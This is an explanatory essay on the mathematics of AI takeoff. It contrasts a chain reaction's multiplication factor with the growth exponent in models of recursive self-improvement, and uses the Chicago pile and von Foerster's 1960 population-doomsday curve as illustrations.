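# Multiplication factor and returns exponent: two meanings of criticality in arguments about AI takeoff

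## Two thresholds for AI that improves AI

An AI system that can do AI research can help build its successor, and if the successor does better research, it can help build a better one still. People who study this feedback loop often ask whether it will "go critical", a phrase from nuclear physics for the point at which a chain reaction keeps itself going. They apply the phrase to two different numbers. The multiplication factor is the average number of further events that each event causes. The growth exponent measures how sharply progress speeds up as the level already reached gets higher. Both numbers have a threshold at 1, so they are easy to mix up, but crossing one threshold leads to very different growth from crossing the other.

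### Good's machine and the words around it

The idea goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the passage tend to omit.

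Good argued that each machine would design a better one, but he didn't specify how much better. Suppose the first successor scores 10 points above its designer, the next one 5 points above that, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, yet the whole series never gains more than 20 points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) took the open problem to be what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its improvements in improving itself further.

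*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing some or all of the research that produces better AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and a "singularity" as the hypothetical end state. Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a point at which a curve goes to infinity, and *finite-time blowup* is a safer name for that. *Takeoff* is a looser term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a "hard takeoff" is one in which an AI improves itself enormously on short timescales, for example by rewriting its own software, before anyone has to build new chip factories.

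"Intelligence explosion" now has more than one definition. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, defines it by speed, as years of AI progress in months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it by shape, as a sustained rise in the growth rate, and mentions finite-time blowup as another reasonable definition. An event can meet the speed definition but not the shape definition. If a laboratory's pace of progress rose tenfold once and stayed there, it would make ten years of progress in one year, but its growth rate would not keep rising.

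Much of the recent modelling concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, on a constant amount of computing. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the training data and the refinements that developers add after training, and the resulting better AI systems improve them further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* distinguishes the *initial speed-up*, the factor by which research accelerates when AI takes over the work, from whether the pace then rises or falls as AI progress feeds back on itself. The word "critical" concerns the second of these.

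### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period divided by its size at the start of that period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. A quantity that grows 10% a month doubles in about 7.3 months.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Since that amount is a shrinking share of the total, the growth rate falls, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time never changes. Growth is *faster than exponential* when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The four quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

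| Kind of growth | 1 year | 1½ years | 1¾ years | 2 years | 3 years | Successive doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 years |
| Exponential | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 8 | 12 months every time |
| Faster than exponential, always finite | 2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 8 | 128 | about 12, 7, 5, 4 months |
| Faster than exponential, with finite-time blowup | 2 | 4 | 8 | no finite value | no finite value | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months |

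The doubling time shrinks in both of the bottom two rows. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on comes to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In the row above it, the doublings also get quicker, but by less and less each time, and their total length grows without limit. The quantity is therefore finite on every date, although it grows extremely fast: a thousand doublings take about ten years and a million take about twenty.

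The kind of growth a process shows can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore roughly exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are valid. Ord finds that finite-time blowup depends less on the choice of scale: if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

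### One event causes 1.1 others

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new events that one event causes in the next round. Take k = 1.1:

- 100 events cause 110, and those cause 121.
- The number of events grows 10% a round, for as long as k stays at 1.1.

When k is 1.1, 100 initial events grow to nearly 12,000 events per round after 50 rounds. The growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of 7.3 rounds. When k is 0.9, the same 100 events cause 90, which cause 81, and the chain dies out after about 1,000 total events.

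Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, before Good's paper. He likened an idea put to a mind to a neutron entering a pile. Most minds seemed to him "subcritical", meaning that an idea gives rise, on average, to less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and may produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that he had no very convincing arguments on the matter. Yudkowsky later took the letter k from the physics of the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. He sorted opinions about AI by whether their metaphorical k was below 1, just above it or far above it. He added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

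### Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last

The growth exponent, *p*, is the power in the equation dA/dt = c·A^p. Here A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises and c is a constant. If p = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If p = 2, a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. Take p = 2 with a first doubling of two years:

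- The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months.
- Infinitely many doublings are over by the end of year four.

Ord credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985 along with a mechanism. Suppose AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers. The researchers run on those computers, so each doubling makes them think twice as fast, and they finish the next one in half the time. For other values of p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it, because the system has to grow by twice as much and grows 2^p times as fast. When p is above 1, this factor is below 1, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

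Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen, and says the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality somewhere before the date it gives. Such an equation can still fit well over a long stretch of growth.

Shrinking doubling times also make "the current doubling time" ambiguous, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* with an illustrative p of 1.39. Suppose the reported doubling time is 4.5 months. If that means capability would double in 4.5 months at today's absolute pace, the blowup comes after 11.5 months. If it means capability would double in 4.5 months at today's percentage growth rate, which is the reading Li and colleagues adopt, the first doubling actually takes 3.9 months and the blowup comes after 16.7 months. If it means the next doubling will actually take 4.5 months, the blowup comes after 19 months.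 The last two readings agree for exponential growth, which is why people rarely say which one they mean.

### Why the shared word causes trouble

Current work calls both thresholds "critical". Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "reproduction number" for AI research and calls the system supercritical when that number exceeds 1, meaning that the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. He notes that this does not by itself imply indefinite growth in total capability. A month later, Li and colleagues write of a "supercritical feedback loop" and of the "critical value" of a growth exponent. In their equation, capability goes to infinity at a finite date if the exponent exceeds that value.

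The same number has different effects as a multiplication factor k and as a returns exponent p. With k = 1.1, every doubling takes the same time. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so the entire infinite series fits into about fifteen times the length of the first. With k = 0.9, the chain stops, whereas with p = 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last and A keeps rising forever, eventually in proportion to the tenth power of time. At exactly 1, a chain of events continues at a steady number per round, while the growth equation gives an exponential. So a person who hears only that AI research is "subcritical" cannot tell whether to expect progress to peter out or to continue without limit.

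### Symbols, and who uses them for what

| Symbol | Meaning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI capability level; in most models, how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing yields | none |
| k | Multiplication factor: new events per event in the next round | 1 |
| T | Generation time: how long one round of the feedback loop takes | none |
| p | Growth exponent in dA/dt = c·A^p | 1 |
| r | Returns to research effort: doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort | 1 |
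| λ | How strongly research output rises with simultaneous effort | none |
| β | How fast further improvements get harder to find | none |

Despite its name, A doubles when a system does the same work with half the computing, even if the system gets no smarter. Ord therefore calls growth in A an "efficiency explosion".

λ and β pull against each other. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers working at once produce only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. β stands for the fact that researchers find the easy ideas first. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the contest in words: growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the simplest software model, where AI does all the research on a constant amount of computing, r =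 λ/β and p = 1 + λ − β. It follows that r and p pass 1 together, though they are usually different numbers.

Notation varies across published work. Ord writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so his k is a rate constant and his r is the exponent called p here. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r for the returns to software research, as in the table. So do Li and colleagues, whose k is the factor that converts AI capability into research labour. Burtsev's r is the baseline productivity of research, and in his minimal model raising it speeds up progress without moving the system closer to his threshold. His λ and β also differ from the λ and β above.

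Confusing these conventions can go unnoticed because the conclusion about the threshold is often still correct. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then r = 2 and p = 1.25. Both are above 1, so the simple model blows up on either reading. But someone who mistook this r for Ord's r would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last, when it takes 84% as long, and would put the blowup at twice the length of the first doubling instead of a little over six times.

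## The multiplication factor: more than one successor per event

The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter on reactors, defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction is subcritical if k is below 1, critical if it is exactly 1 and supercritical if it is above 1. Because k does not include time, calculating how fast a chain reaction grows also requires the generation time T. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a chapter in a US reactor handbook, defines T as the time it takes neutrons from one generation to cause the fissions that produce the next.

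### From k to a growth curve

Suppose a chain starts with N0 events. They cause N0·k events in the next round, those cause N0·k², and the n-th round after the start has N0·k^n. If every round lasts T, then t/T rounds fit into a time t, so

N(t) = N0·k^(t/T)

This is the same curve as N0·e^(t·ln(k)/T), an exponential with a continuous growth rate of ln(k)/T and a doubling time of T·ln(2)/ln(k). With k = 1.1 and rounds of one week, the continuous rate is 9.5% a week, which compounds to 10% over each full week. When k is close to 1, ln(k) is nearly equal to k − 1, so a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a simpler growth rate, k − 1 divided by the lifetime of a neutron.

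The doubling time depends on k and T but not on N, so a chain of a billion events takes as long to double as a chain of a hundred. No finite k produces a finite-time blowup while T stays fixed, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and multiplying by k a finite number of times gives a finite result. With k = 1,000 and rounds of one day, a single event leads after 30 days to 10^90 events in the latest round, but the next thousandfold increase still takes one day, as the first did. A larger k shortens every doubling by the same amount. If each round were shorter than the one before, an unlimited number of rounds might fit before a given date, and the argument would no longer hold.

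The factor is also an average, and a small chain can differ greatly from it. Suppose each event has a 55% chance of causing two further events and a 45% chance of causing none, so k = 1.1. A chain that starts from one event has an 82% chance of dying out, even though k is above 1. With 100 starting events, the chance that all their chains die out is about two in a billion.

### Below 1, a steady source gets amplified and levels off

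In a subcritical reactor, where k is below 1, the chain reaction cannot sustain itself, but fission continues. Any neutron that enters from outside still causes some fissions, which release more neutrons, and these cause further fissions for a while. Groh (2004) warns students in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals* that the algebra can obscure this.

Now let a source add S new events in every round. Each round then contains S events from the source plus k times the events of the round before. The total stops changing when N = S + k·N, which gives

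N = S/(1 − k)

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* has the same formula for the steady neutron level of a shut-down reactor. In an example from *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a section of the same handbook, a source of 100 neutrons per generation and a k of 0.6 lead to a steady 250. The source is amplified 2.5 times. The amplification rises steeply as k nears 1:

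| k | Amplification, 1/(1 − k) | Final level with 100 source events per round | Rounds needed to reach 99% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 459 |

At exactly k = 1, a source of 100 events per round adds 100 to the level every round, so the level grows linearly for as long as the source continues. The formula for the final level divides by zero because this growth has no finite limit, but the level is still finite at every date. Above k = 1, the growth is exponential.

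Crossing the threshold also makes little difference at first. If two chains start from nothing with the same source of 100 events per round, the one with k = 0.99 reaches a level of 956 after ten rounds, and the one with k = 1.01 reaches 1,046. With a little noise in the measurements, someone who watched only those ten rounds could not tell which chain they had. After 50 rounds the levels are about 3,950 and 6,450. After 500 rounds the subcritical chain has almost reached its ceiling of 10,000, and the supercritical one is at 1.4 million.

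### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky took his metaphor from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a racquets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's athletic field. It was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in them, called a pile. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team measured their approach to the threshold. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and the team used these as the steady source instead of adding one. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

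The reading was 42 counts a minute when the pile was 15 layers high, 470 at layer 36, 1,940 at layer 47 and 12,400 at layer 54. A bigger pile would have given higher readings anyway, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. That ratio would have stayed constant if the material could only just have sustained a chain in a pile of infinite size. Instead it fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, on course to reach zero at about layer 56. The team could therefore predict the threshold before crossing it. While they laid the 57th layer, they kept strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, in the pile to hold k below 1.

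On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled the last cadmium rod out of the pile in steps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, describes how the recorded neutron level climbed after each step and then flattened out where Fermi had predicted. Each step raised k closer to 1, so the neutron level settled at a higher multiple of what the uranium emitted on its own. After the final withdrawal, of one foot, Fermi told Arthur Compton, the project's director, that this time the level would keep climbing. Every few minutes he calculated the rate of rise on his slide rule. Once the rate was constant, which is the mark of an exponential, he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. The pile ran for 28 minutes and, according to Fermi's report, was producing about half a watt at the end.

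### Why the pile grew slowly

According to Fermi's report, k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles every 1,156 generations. The doubling took more than a minute because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, it would have taken about a second, since a neutron in a graphite pile lives for roughly a thousandth of a second.

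When a uranium atom splits, it releases most of its neutrons, called *prompt neutrons*, almost at once. Some of the radioactive fragments emit another neutron, called a *delayed neutron*, when they decay seconds or even a minute later. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a University of Chicago team measured delayed neutrons in the spring of 1942. They fired a cyclotron beam at a target beside 106 pounds of uranium oxide, switched the beam off, and recorded how the neutron count fell. They found emitters with half-lives of 2.5, 7, 24 and 57 seconds, and estimated that 1.0 ± 0.2% of all neutrons were delayed. Later measurements gave about 0.65%, and Yudkowsky uses 0.6%.

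If 0.6% of neutrons were delayed, each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 others, 0.9946 prompt and 0.006 delayed. The pile was subcritical on prompt neutrons alone. One neutron set off a prompt chain of about 185 neutrons in all, or 1/(1 − 0.9946), which ended within a second or so. The chain left behind fragments that would later emit, on average, 1.11 delayed neutrons, each of which set off another short chain. The pile could grow only as fast as the fragments decayed, which takes about 13 seconds on average. A chain with k = 1.11 and T = 13 seconds doubles in about 86 seconds.

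Yudkowsky has the pile doubling every two minutes, which seems a little too slow for a k of 1.0006. Fermi's report has the intensity rising by "approximately" a factor of 2 every minute with the cadmium fully out, and gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. Growth by a factor of e in two minutes means a doubling every 83 seconds, close to the 86 seconds worked out above. The Smyth Report, which drew on Fermi's, explains relaxation time as the time to double, and a reader who applied that to Fermi's two minutes would get Yudkowsky's figure. Alternatively, the pile may really have doubled every two minutes that day if the rod was still partly in, but then k was below 1.0006.

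Yudkowsky adds that a pile with the same k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second. This implies a generation time of about 0.00009 seconds, which fits a reactor that uses water to slow its neutrons. Neutrons survive longer in graphite, and with a generation time of a thousandth of a second the pile would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. Anyone standing next to it would still have been in danger, because a pile that doubles every 1.2 seconds grows more than a quadrillionfold in a minute unless heat or damage stops it first. The real pile did not quite double in a minute.

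Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable as long as the chain reaction needs them to sustain itself. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is *prompt critical*. The Smyth Report suggested building a typical pile to have a k of 1.01 with every control rod out, which is a safe margin if 1.0% of neutrons are delayed. If the share is 0.65%, a pile at 1.01 is prompt critical. The rods would normally have kept k well below that, but the controllable range is narrow. Raising k from 1.0006 to 1.01, less than one percentage point, cuts the doubling time in graphite from over a minute to a fraction of a second.

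At the other end of the band, growth can be arbitrarily slow. Fermi found that with one of the control rods a centimetre past the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. The pile was supercritical, but its intensity took that long to grow by a factor of e.

### A bank account has a higher k than the pile

A savings account that pays 2% a year has a multiplication factor of 1.02 per year. Its excess over 1 is 33 times the pile's, but the balance takes 35 years to double. The IAEA's training text works through a reactor with a k of 1.012, also lower than the account's, in which neutrons live for 60 millionths of a second and none are delayed. The number of neutrons grows 7.4-fold in a hundredth of a second and about 485-million-fold in a tenth of a second.

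| Chain | k | Generation time T | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account at 2% a year | 1.02 | 1 year | 35 years |
| Chicago pile, all neutrons | 1.0006 | 0.08 seconds on average | about 1½ minutes |
| Same k, prompt neutrons only | 1.0006 | about 0.001 seconds | about 1.2 seconds |
| IAEA's reactor without delayed neutrons | 1.012 | 0.00006 seconds | 0.0035 seconds |

The order of the values in the k column does not predict the order of those in the last column. The value of k also depends on what counts as a round. The savings account has a k of 1.0017 per month or 1.22 per decade, and the pile has a k of 1.0006 if every neutron counts as a generation or 1.11 if only the delayed ones do. Changing the length of the round changes k but never moves it across 1. So "k above 1" means that a process grows, but "k far above 1" means little unless we know how long a round takes.

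### Turing's supercritical minds

Turing used the pile in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to answer an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He granted that someone might put an idea into a machine, get a response and then see the machine fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, when a neutron enters a pile below critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably grow until it destroyed the pile. He thought animal minds were very definitely subcritical, like the small pile. He described this comparison and another about peeling an onion as "recitations tending to produce belief".

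Turing's test for a subcritical mind, that it produces on average less than one idea in reply to each idea, uses the neutron engineers' definition of k. The behaviour he expected from a supercritical mind matches that definition less closely. He wrote that an idea put to such a mind may grow into a whole theory of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas", but a mind with a k of 0.9 would do that too. Each idea it received would lead to nine more on average, and some chains would run much longer. A mind with a k of 1.1 might often produce little from a single idea, since chains that start from one event frequently die out by chance. To tell the two minds apart, one would have to put many ideas to each and wait a long time.

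Turing gave no generation time either, so his question is whether a machine's thinking would keep going, not how fast it would go. Counting successors also treats all ideas as equal. That works for neutrons, since one neutron is as good as another at splitting uranium. But a research programme in which each idea led to exactly one new one, a k of 1, could still speed up enormously if each idea made the next one easier to find or more useful.

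## The returns exponent: growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Economists have an equation for how much each idea helps or hinders the search for the next one. Charles Jones published it in 1995, in a theory of how research drives economic growth, and several recent models of AI that improves AI start from it, as Ord notes:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

For Jones, A was the level of technology. In the AI models it is the capability level. E is the research effort under way, which one can picture as a number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and in Jones's theory it is at most 1. The last factor, A^(1−β), is the effect of past progress on present progress:

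- If β is 0, the factor is A itself. The same staff adds twice as much when the level is twice as high, so a fixed staff can keep up a constant percentage growth rate.
- If β is 1, the factor is constant, and the same staff adds the same amount every year.
- If β is 2, the same staff adds half as much when the level is twice as high.

When β is above 0 and the staff is fixed, A's percentage growth rate falls over time, and in the long run A rises as t^(1/β). Jones therefore suggested that technological progress had been exponential because technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing number of people kept progress going.

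Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·E^λ·A^(−β), the form used in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. This balance is stable because the factor A^(−β) lowers A's growth rate when A grows faster than this and lets it rise when A grows more slowly. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. With r = 1.5 and a research force that doubles every 15 years, technology doubles every 10 years.

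### AI does all the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing, C. Since A is the useful work that a unit of computing yields, the total effort is E = C·A. Put that into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p, with c = δ·C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The amount of computing, C, affects c but not p. With λ = 0.5, doubling C makes growth about 1.4 times as fast at any given A.

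Since λ = r·β, the exponent can also be written as

p = 1 + β·(r − 1)

So as long as β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is, but away from that threshold p and r differ unless β is 1. The earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, had an r of 2 and a p of 1.25. If λ and β are both twice as large, r is still 2 but p is 1.5, and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last instead of 84%. GovAI uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of 1.386 and a p of 1.39, almost the same because β is close to 1.

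Researchers can estimate r from the growth rates of effort and technology, but they also need β to get p. A good estimate of r can therefore show whether growth in this model reaches infinity at a finite date, but not how soon.

The result depends heavily on the step E = C·A. If progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, the same chips run proportionally more automated researchers, so the step is close to true by definition. If progress reduces the compute needed to train systems, a developer gets better researchers rather than more of them. Treating a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of researchers is then an assumption, which GovAI calls potentially questionable. If effective labour rose only as the square root of A, the exponent would be 1 + λ/2 − β, and r would have to exceed 2 before the model blew up. GovAI also notes that labour could instead rise faster than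 A, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The model could then blow up with an r below 1.

Epoch AI separately worries that the equation counts only thinking as an input to research. Research also needs experiments, and if software progress doesn't make those much cheaper to run, the simple model overstates the case for a blowup.

### The solutions below, at and above 1

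To solve dA/dt = c·A^p, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. Let A0 be the starting level and g0 = c·A0^(p−1) the starting growth rate. If p is anything other than 1,

A(t) = A0·[1 − (p−1)·g0·t]^(−1/(p−1))

and if p = 1,

A(t) = A0·e^(g0·t)

When p is below 1, the term (p−1) is negative, so the bracket grows steadily with time and A rises as a power of time, t^(1/(1−p)). When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

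t* = 1/((p−1)·g0)

Because A is the bracket raised to a negative power, it passes every finite level before t*. With p = 2, A is proportional to 1/(t* − t), whose graph is a hyperbola. Economists call all growth with p above 1 hyperbolic. In the table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

| p | Shape of growth | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) take | Infinity after |
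|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times as long | 384 years | never |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 1.41 times as long | 28 years | never |
| 1 | Exponential | equally long | 3 years 9 months | never |
| 1.25 | Hyperbolic | 0.84 times as long | 23 months | 28 months |
| 1.39 | Hyperbolic | 0.76 times as long | 18 months | 19 months |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | half as long | 9 months | 9 months, about six hours later |

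When r is below 1, A still rises forever in the equation, and the rise need not slow in absolute terms. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, p is 0.75, and A gains more each month than the month before. The monthly gains shrink only if p is below 0, and even then A eventually passes any given level. People often describe this region as if growth halts there. Epoch AI uses Ajeya Cotra's pair "foom" and "fizzle" for the outcomes on either side of r = 1, and GovAI writes that progress fades over time when r is below 1.

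When p is above 1, the growth rate at any moment is 1/((p−1)·(t* − t)), where t* is the date at which the solution reaches infinity. That date can therefore be calculated from p and the current growth rate. When the growth rate has risen tenfold, nine-tenths of the time to t* has passed. Each doubling of the growing quantity uses up the same share of the remaining time, which is half if p = 2 and 24% if p = 1.39.

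### Why exponential growth is a knife-edge

A chain of events with a constant multiplication factor grows exponentially for every k above 1, but the growth equation is exponential only if p is exactly 1, which requires λ and β to be equal. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth reaches infinity after 54 years when p is 1.01 and never does when p is 0.99. Economists call such a solution a knife-edge, because any deviation in either direction leads to a different kind of growth.

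Nothing in the model pushes λ towards β. In Jones's original setting, by contrast, technology grows exponentially for any positive β, as long as the research force grows exponentially and independently of A. Exponential growth becomes a special case only when A determines E.

Over any observable range, though, growth with p near 1 may differ little from growth with p exactly 1. With p = 1.01, a thousandfold rise in A shortens the doubling time from 4.5 months to 4.2. Only very clean data could distinguish this from a plain exponential.

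Ord objects that the knife-edge argument assumes research follows a power law, which nobody knows to be true. For any rule dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If f(A) = c·A^p, the integral is finite for every p above 1. If f(A) = A·log(A), which rises faster than A but slower than A^p for any p above 1, the integral is infinite, so A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite on every date. A rule like that could arise if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord grants that in a continuous equation the range between exponential growth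 and infinite growth at a finite date is narrow, and that crowding or the exhaustion of easy ideas could easily push the process out of it.

### Nineteen months

Take p = 1.39 and suppose the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39) = 0.763 times as long as the one before it: 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and so on. The sum of an endless series like this is the first term divided by one minus the ratio:

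4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months

| Growth in A so far | Reached after | The next doubling takes | Steady doubling every 4.5 months would have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2-fold |
| 8-fold | 10.6 months | 2 months | 5-fold |
| 32-fold | 14.1 months | 5 weeks | 9-fold |
| 1,024-fold | 17.7 months | 9 days | 15-fold |
| About a million-fold | 18.9 months | 15 hours | 18-fold |
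| About a billion-fold | 18.99 months | 1 hour | 19-fold |

The two paths stay fairly close for most of the first year. At month 19, steady doubling has raised A about 19-fold, while the model with p = 1.39 no longer has a finite value.

The formula for t* gives the same date. A first doubling that takes 4.5 months implies a starting growth rate g0 of 13.5% a month, and 1/(0.39 × 0.135) is 19 months.

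The numbers come from GovAI, which based the 4.5 months on estimates of how fast better software makes training more efficient. GovAI added up only nine doublings, which take about 17 months. By then the growth rate has risen more than tenfold, so a year of progress at the starting pace takes about five weeks. Li and colleagues extended the sum to infinitely many doublings, which take 19 months in total. The inputs are somewhat suspect, because a λ of 1.40 is above the maximum of 1 in Jones's theory and would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. The calculation depends only on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39, but the estimate of β comes from the same fit.

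### What the infinity means

An infinite A would require a fixed set of chips to do an infinite amount of useful work. The model must therefore fail before t*, and the table shows where it becomes hard to believe. In the last row, AI researchers would have one hour to find, test and install an improvement that halves the compute needed for all AI work. GovAI calls the infinite result impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. It adds that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question.

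Ord builds a ceiling into the model by subtracting a correction that starts out negligible and grows faster than the main term: dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K, where K is a large constant. Growth follows the original curve closely at first and then levels off where f(A) equals K. In the 19-month example, a ceiling a thousand times above the starting level would come into play around month 18, and a ceiling a billion times above it around month 19. A forecaster who uses the model can therefore be badly wrong about how far growth goes and still be roughly right about when it is fastest, if the equation holds that long. A minimum length for each round of improvement, however, would slow growth well before any ceiling on A.

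An infinite value is harmless for some measures, but not for useful work per unit of computing. Ord's example of a harmless case is the average time a system runs between mistakes. If the system's success rate climbs to 100% by some date, that average becomes infinite on that date, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

### The world population was due to become infinite in November 2026

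The date at which one well-known hyperbolic fit reaches infinity has already arrived. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Willms sets out the underlying growth equation in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and its best-fitting exponent is about 2. At that exponent, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and each doubling takes half of the time left before the date.

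In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on this curve it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

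About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, going by the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). If population had followed a curve with p = 2 from 3 billion in November 1960 to infinity 66 years later, it would have reached 8 billion around 2002 and nearly 200 billion by November 2025.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections were relatively accurate until about 1993. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. But according to Shendruk, population growth had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising with the population, so tracking that rate would have revealed the failure some 25 years before the total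 did. The total took so long because the population had got ahead of the curve, and the falling growth rate needed decades to use up that lead.

The margin of five and a half years measured how precisely 24 data points fixed the date if the law continued to hold. It left out the chance that the law would stop holding. The same is true of any margin that a forecaster puts on a blowup date by fitting λ and β to past data.

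Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children, which is what happened. Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion section describes future limits that would keep the population within bounds. Both seem right. The equation has no term for such a choice, and the authors knew that something outside it would have to intervene.

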